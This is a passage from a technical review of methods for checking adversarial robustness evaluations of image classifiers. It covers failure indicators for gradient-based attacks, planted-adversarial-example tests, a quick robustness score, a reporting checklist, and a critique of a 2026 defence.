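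Sometimes a paper's own results include a warning sign. In the original evaluation of SOAP, a defense that Croce and colleagues later broke almost completely, a one-step attack was often stronger than PGD, which violates the first rule in the list above.

### Six signs that an attack has failed

Pintor and colleagues wrote software with six indicators, each of which detects one way a gradient-based attack can fail. Such an attack is meant to lower its objective, a number that falls as the model gets closer to giving the image a wrong label.

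| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or its calculation gives an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | the objective varies by 10% or more between almost identical images | EOT |
| Silent success | the attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one | return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | the objective was still falling when the attack stopped | more steps or a different step size |
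| Transfer failure | the perturbation fools the stand-in model but not the real defence | an objective that includes the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | the attack fails even with no limit on the change | a different objective |

For unstable predictions, the software draws 100 random points very close to the image and averages the relative change in the objective. For incomplete optimisation, it records the lowest objective reached by each step t, written L̂(t), and calculates how much of the total fall came in the last ten of n steps:

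$$D=\frac{|\hat L(n)-\hat L(n-10)|}{\max_t \hat L(t)-\min_t \hat L(t)}$$

The indicator triggers if D is at least 1%.

The evaluator first checks the gradients and the stability of predictions on about ten images, because a fault in either would waste an attack on the full set. After fixing any fault, the evaluator attacks all the images, checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, and repeats the attack where necessary. If the attack still fails and none of the checks shows a problem, the evaluator tries another ten images with no limit on how much the attack can change them.

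Pintor and colleagues found silent success, a programming fault, in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

They tested the method on seven defences, most of which were already known to have been evaluated incorrectly. The middle column below gives the lower of two APGD results, one with cross-entropy loss and one with the ratio loss.

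| Defence | Original attack | Better of two APGD attacks | Attack after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 3% |

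Each figure comes from only 100 images, but falls of 32 to 94 points are far too large to be sampling error. For four of the seven defences, running both APGD attacks would have been enough. Running only one could have been badly misleading, since distillation kept 99% accuracy under cross-entropy and the detector kept 68% under the ratio loss. The indicators clearly helped with the other three defences, which rely on noisy gradients, random transformations or a step without a usable gradient. The control, an ordinary adversarially trained network with 48% robust accuracy, triggered no indicators.

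Pintor and colleagues stress that a stronger attack may still exist even when no indicator triggers. The last two remedies also require a person to design a new objective.

The indicators can also raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six more robust networks, five of them from RobustBench, and the unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images for every network. They call all six evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still find the adversarial examples within 8/255, and for ordinary adversarially trained networks, other strong attacks have lowered AutoAttack's figures by only about 0.1 points.

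### Planting adversarial examples

An evaluator can also give the attack a problem with a known answer. Carlini and colleagues had suggested trying new attacks on deliberately broken models, and Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned the idea into a standard test. They modify the defended network so that every test image has an adversarial example within the budget, then run the authors' own attack. For each test image x, the evaluator takes these steps:

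1. Draw random altered copies of x, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its limit.
2. Pass all the copies through the defended network, but stop before its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, "inside" and "limit", until it labels every copy correctly. The original image counts as "inside", so every copy at the limit is now an adversarial example for x.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from x, and record whether it changes the label.
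5. Try about as many random changes as the attack made queries, to see how easy the problem is.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. A sound attack should score close to 1, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. Unlike the failure indicators, the test works for attacks that don't use gradients.

The evaluator has to adjust the test's difficulty. More "inside" copies make the planted examples harder to find, and more "limit" copies make them easier to find. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack almost always succeeds. The attack fails the test if it doesn't reach that success rate on any version, or if random changes succeed about as often. Authors who want to pass can make the problem too easy, so a score means little unless they also report how often random changes succeed.

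A defence that rejects suspicious inputs needs two versions of the test, one in which the planted examples are images that the detector accepts and another in which the attacker has to find images that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one of them.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences with flawed evaluations, and 11 of the original attacks failed. Nobody had yet broken two of those 11 defences:

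- For a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had left part of the network updating itself during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze that part and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the test score rose to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1%.
- For a detector by Yang and colleagues, the original attack scored 0.26 on one version of the test and 0.63 on the other because it ignored the detector. An attack on both parts scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

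In one of the two flawed evaluations that passed, the attack tried to steer the network away from its predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't detect this because the modified network always labels the starting image correctly. In the other, the planted examples were too easy to find, and random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time.

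The test detected flaws in 11 of the 13 original evaluations, so the 95% interval for its detection rate is about 55% to 98%. All 13 were flawed, so the study can't give a false-alarm rate. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, although they had broken their defences. A failed test therefore means that a better attack probably exists, not that the defence is sound.

The standard version also needs a network with an ordinary last layer. It may not suit diffusion purifiers, because step 3 requires the new layer to separate the two groups of copies perfectly. Zimmermann and colleagues had to skip a few images for one randomised defence, probably because of its randomness. A diffusion purifier adds much more noise and shrinks the differences between copies, so separation could fail far more often.

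### How well a quick score agrees with a full attack

Automated toolkits now combine such checks with large collections of attacks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) is an open-source toolkit with more than 50 attacks and 28 defences. It screens a model for gradient masking before the long attacks begin, tests several kinds of limit on the change to the input, and links the results to regulations such as the EU AI Act.

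Its quick score, the Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI), comes from earlier work and requires no attack. It measures how well the network separates the classes in its last hidden layer:

$$\text{RDI}=\frac{d_{\text{between}}-d_{\text{within}}}{d_{\text{between}}}$$

d_between is the average distance between the centres of two classes, and d_within is the average distance from an image to the centre of its own class. Negative values count as zero.

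Talluri reports a Kendall correlation of 0.82 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.93) between the RDI and AutoAttack rankings of ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. This correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The scores listed in the paper give 0.87, with 42 of 45 pairs in the same order. The three reversed pairs are among the four closest, with gaps of about half a point or less, and one of them consists of the two top-ranked networks. RDI can therefore detect large differences between such networks but can't reliably rank those with similar scores.

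It is less clear that RDI can expose a false claim of robustness, because all ten networks were robust to some degree. An undefended network may also separate clean images well, so it might get a high score too. Talluri notes that the evidence for RDI covers only convolutional networks, not transformers or language models.

The masking check has a similar weakness. One of its three signals triggers when the average gradient is larger than 0.1, but many masked networks have gradients close to zero, so this signal would miss them. Talluri reports a 92% detection rate on 12 configurations known to mask gradients, but chose the threshold on those same 12. On the RobustBench networks, the signal flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy, which isn't evidence that their gradients are misleading.

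Talluri reports computing times of about 12 seconds per model for RDI and 360 seconds for full AutoAttack. In the RobustBench paper, AutoAttack took hours on the full CIFAR-10 test set, so the 360 seconds presumably cover far fewer images. The 30-fold saving is hard to interpret without knowing how many images were used.

The tests with several kinds of limit are more useful. On average, the ten networks' worst result across all limits was 23.5 points below their accuracy under the usual per-pixel limit. This gap is important for anyone deploying the networks, but it doesn't refute their authors' claims. Carlini and colleagues count an attack as a break only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model.

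### A minimum report

Most of the errors in earlier sections would have been easier to spot if authors had reported eight items.

| Item | What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | type and size of the allowed change; what the attacker knows, including any random draws | comparing defences that faced different attackers |
| Attack and its budget | library and version, loss, steps, step size, restarts; whether gradients pass through the whole defence | mistaking a weak attack for a robust model |
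| Test inputs | number, how the authors chose them, 95% interval | treating a lucky sample of images as an improvement |
| Attack seeds | number of reruns on the same network, and their spread | relying on one lucky or unlucky run |
| Training seeds | number of separately trained networks, and their spread | crediting a method for one lucky network |
| Defence draws | number in each gradient and in the final score; whether the score uses one draw, an average, a vote or the worst result | comparing a single try with worst-case-of-N accuracy |
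| Clean accuracy | accuracy of the complete defence without an attack, beside robust accuracy | overlooking what the defence costs in everyday use |
| Hardware and timings | processor, batch size, number of timed runs, median and spread | mistaking slow code or an old graphics card for a property of the defence |

The attack row should include the library because AttackBench found large differences between versions of the same attack. Readers can also use the number of images to catch misprints. Pintor and colleagues write that their attack on JPEG compression reduced accuracy to 0.01%, which is impossible with 100 images. Their table shows that they meant 1%.

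These items describe an evaluation but don't prove that the attack worked, so authors should also report the planted-example score or, where that test doesn't fit the defence, the failure indicators.

### A 2026 defence checked against the table

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu et al., 2026) reports 76.63 ± 0.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That is about 3 points higher than the best network on RobustBench, though the two figures come from different attacks. The network represents an image with many small rotating vectors, called oscillators, which pull their neighbours into alignment. It trains first without labels and then with them, and never on attacked images. Because the oscillators start in random positions, the paper uses the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences.

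| Item | Reported | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 8/255 per pixel value, white-box attacker | whether the attacker knows the random starting positions |
| Attack and its budget | two APGD attacks with default settings, from RobustBench's code | version of the code |
| Test inputs | nothing for the attacks | number of images, how they chose them, interval |
| Attack seeds | nothing | number of reruns and their spread |
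| Training seeds | five networks, ±0.76 points | spread for the CIFAR-100 result and the comparison networks |
| Defence draws | 20 in each gradient | number in the final score and how they combined them |
| Clean accuracy | 86.81% | nothing |
| Hardware and timings | one Nvidia RTX A6000, estimated training computation | all running times |

Habibi and colleagues do better than many authors on training seeds, the item that takes the most computation. But they don't report the number of images, so the sampling error is unknown. The 95% interval around 76.63% would be about ±0.8 points with 10,000 images and ±3.7 points with 512.

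Their other results cast more doubt on the headline accuracy of 76.63% than the omissions do. Perturbations transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced the network's accuracy to 70.59%. Since every measured value is an upper bound on robust accuracy, 70.59% is the better estimate, and counting an image as robust only if it withstands both attacks could lower it further. White-box attacks should also lower accuracy more than transferred ones, so this result is a warning sign of gradient masking. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower the figure, but they keep the headline and claim a 5.34-point lead over DiffPure's 71.29%. At 70.59% that lead disappears, and later attacks reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 46%.

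They argue against gradient masking because the gradient-free Square Attack left accuracy higher, at 81.81%. As with DiffPure, this is weak evidence because the defence is random, and Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that randomness in the model is the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail.

The appendix also leaves unclear which training settings produced the headline figure, giving 400 rounds of pretraining in one place and 700 in another. A table of single runs lists 74.20% robust accuracy for the 400-round default, more than three standard deviations below the headline average. The 700-round run scored 77.66%, and its clean accuracy of 86.81% matches the one reported beside the headline figure. Two other rows have identical settings but robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%. Either one row contains a mistake, or training occasionally fails badly and the ±0.76 doesn't reflect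 it.

A simple check would be to run standard AutoAttack on the version with fixed starting positions, which scored 76.81% in the same table, about the same as the random version. Because the fixed version has no randomness to hamper the attacks, all four parts of AutoAttack could run on it, and Square Attack would be a more informative test for masking.

### What small groups can afford

Most of the eight items need no extra computation, so full reporting is practical even for a small group. Authors already know their threat model, attack settings, number of images, defence draws and hardware, and they almost always have the clean accuracy. CVPR estimates that its required sections take about five minutes to complete. The sampling error takes one line of arithmetic, and the results for each image fit in one small file.

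Several checks on the attack also take almost no extra work. The indicators for silent success and incomplete optimisation use values the attack has already calculated, and three others need only about ten images. The planted-example test takes more work, but a few dozen images are enough to expose an attack that succeeds 4% of the time. Repeated timings of a defence usually take only minutes.

Records are much easier to keep during a project than to reconstruct afterwards. Three weeks before its deadline, CVPR acknowledged that some authors might have little time to gather detailed data, but it kept the form mandatory. Habibi and colleagues explain that they hadn't systematically recorded running times.

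Rerunning a strong attack can take a lot of computation, especially on a diffusion purifier, but authors can estimate the spread on a subset of images. Training with several seeds is the one item that a small group may not have the computing power to do, though the amount needed depends on the method. Habibi and colleagues estimate that training their network five times takes about one-seventieth of the computation used to train RobustBench's leading network once. A group that can train only one network can limit its claim to that network.

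NeurIPS accepts the excuse that error bars would take too much computation. That is reasonable for variation across training seeds, but it is never a good reason to leave out the sampling error.
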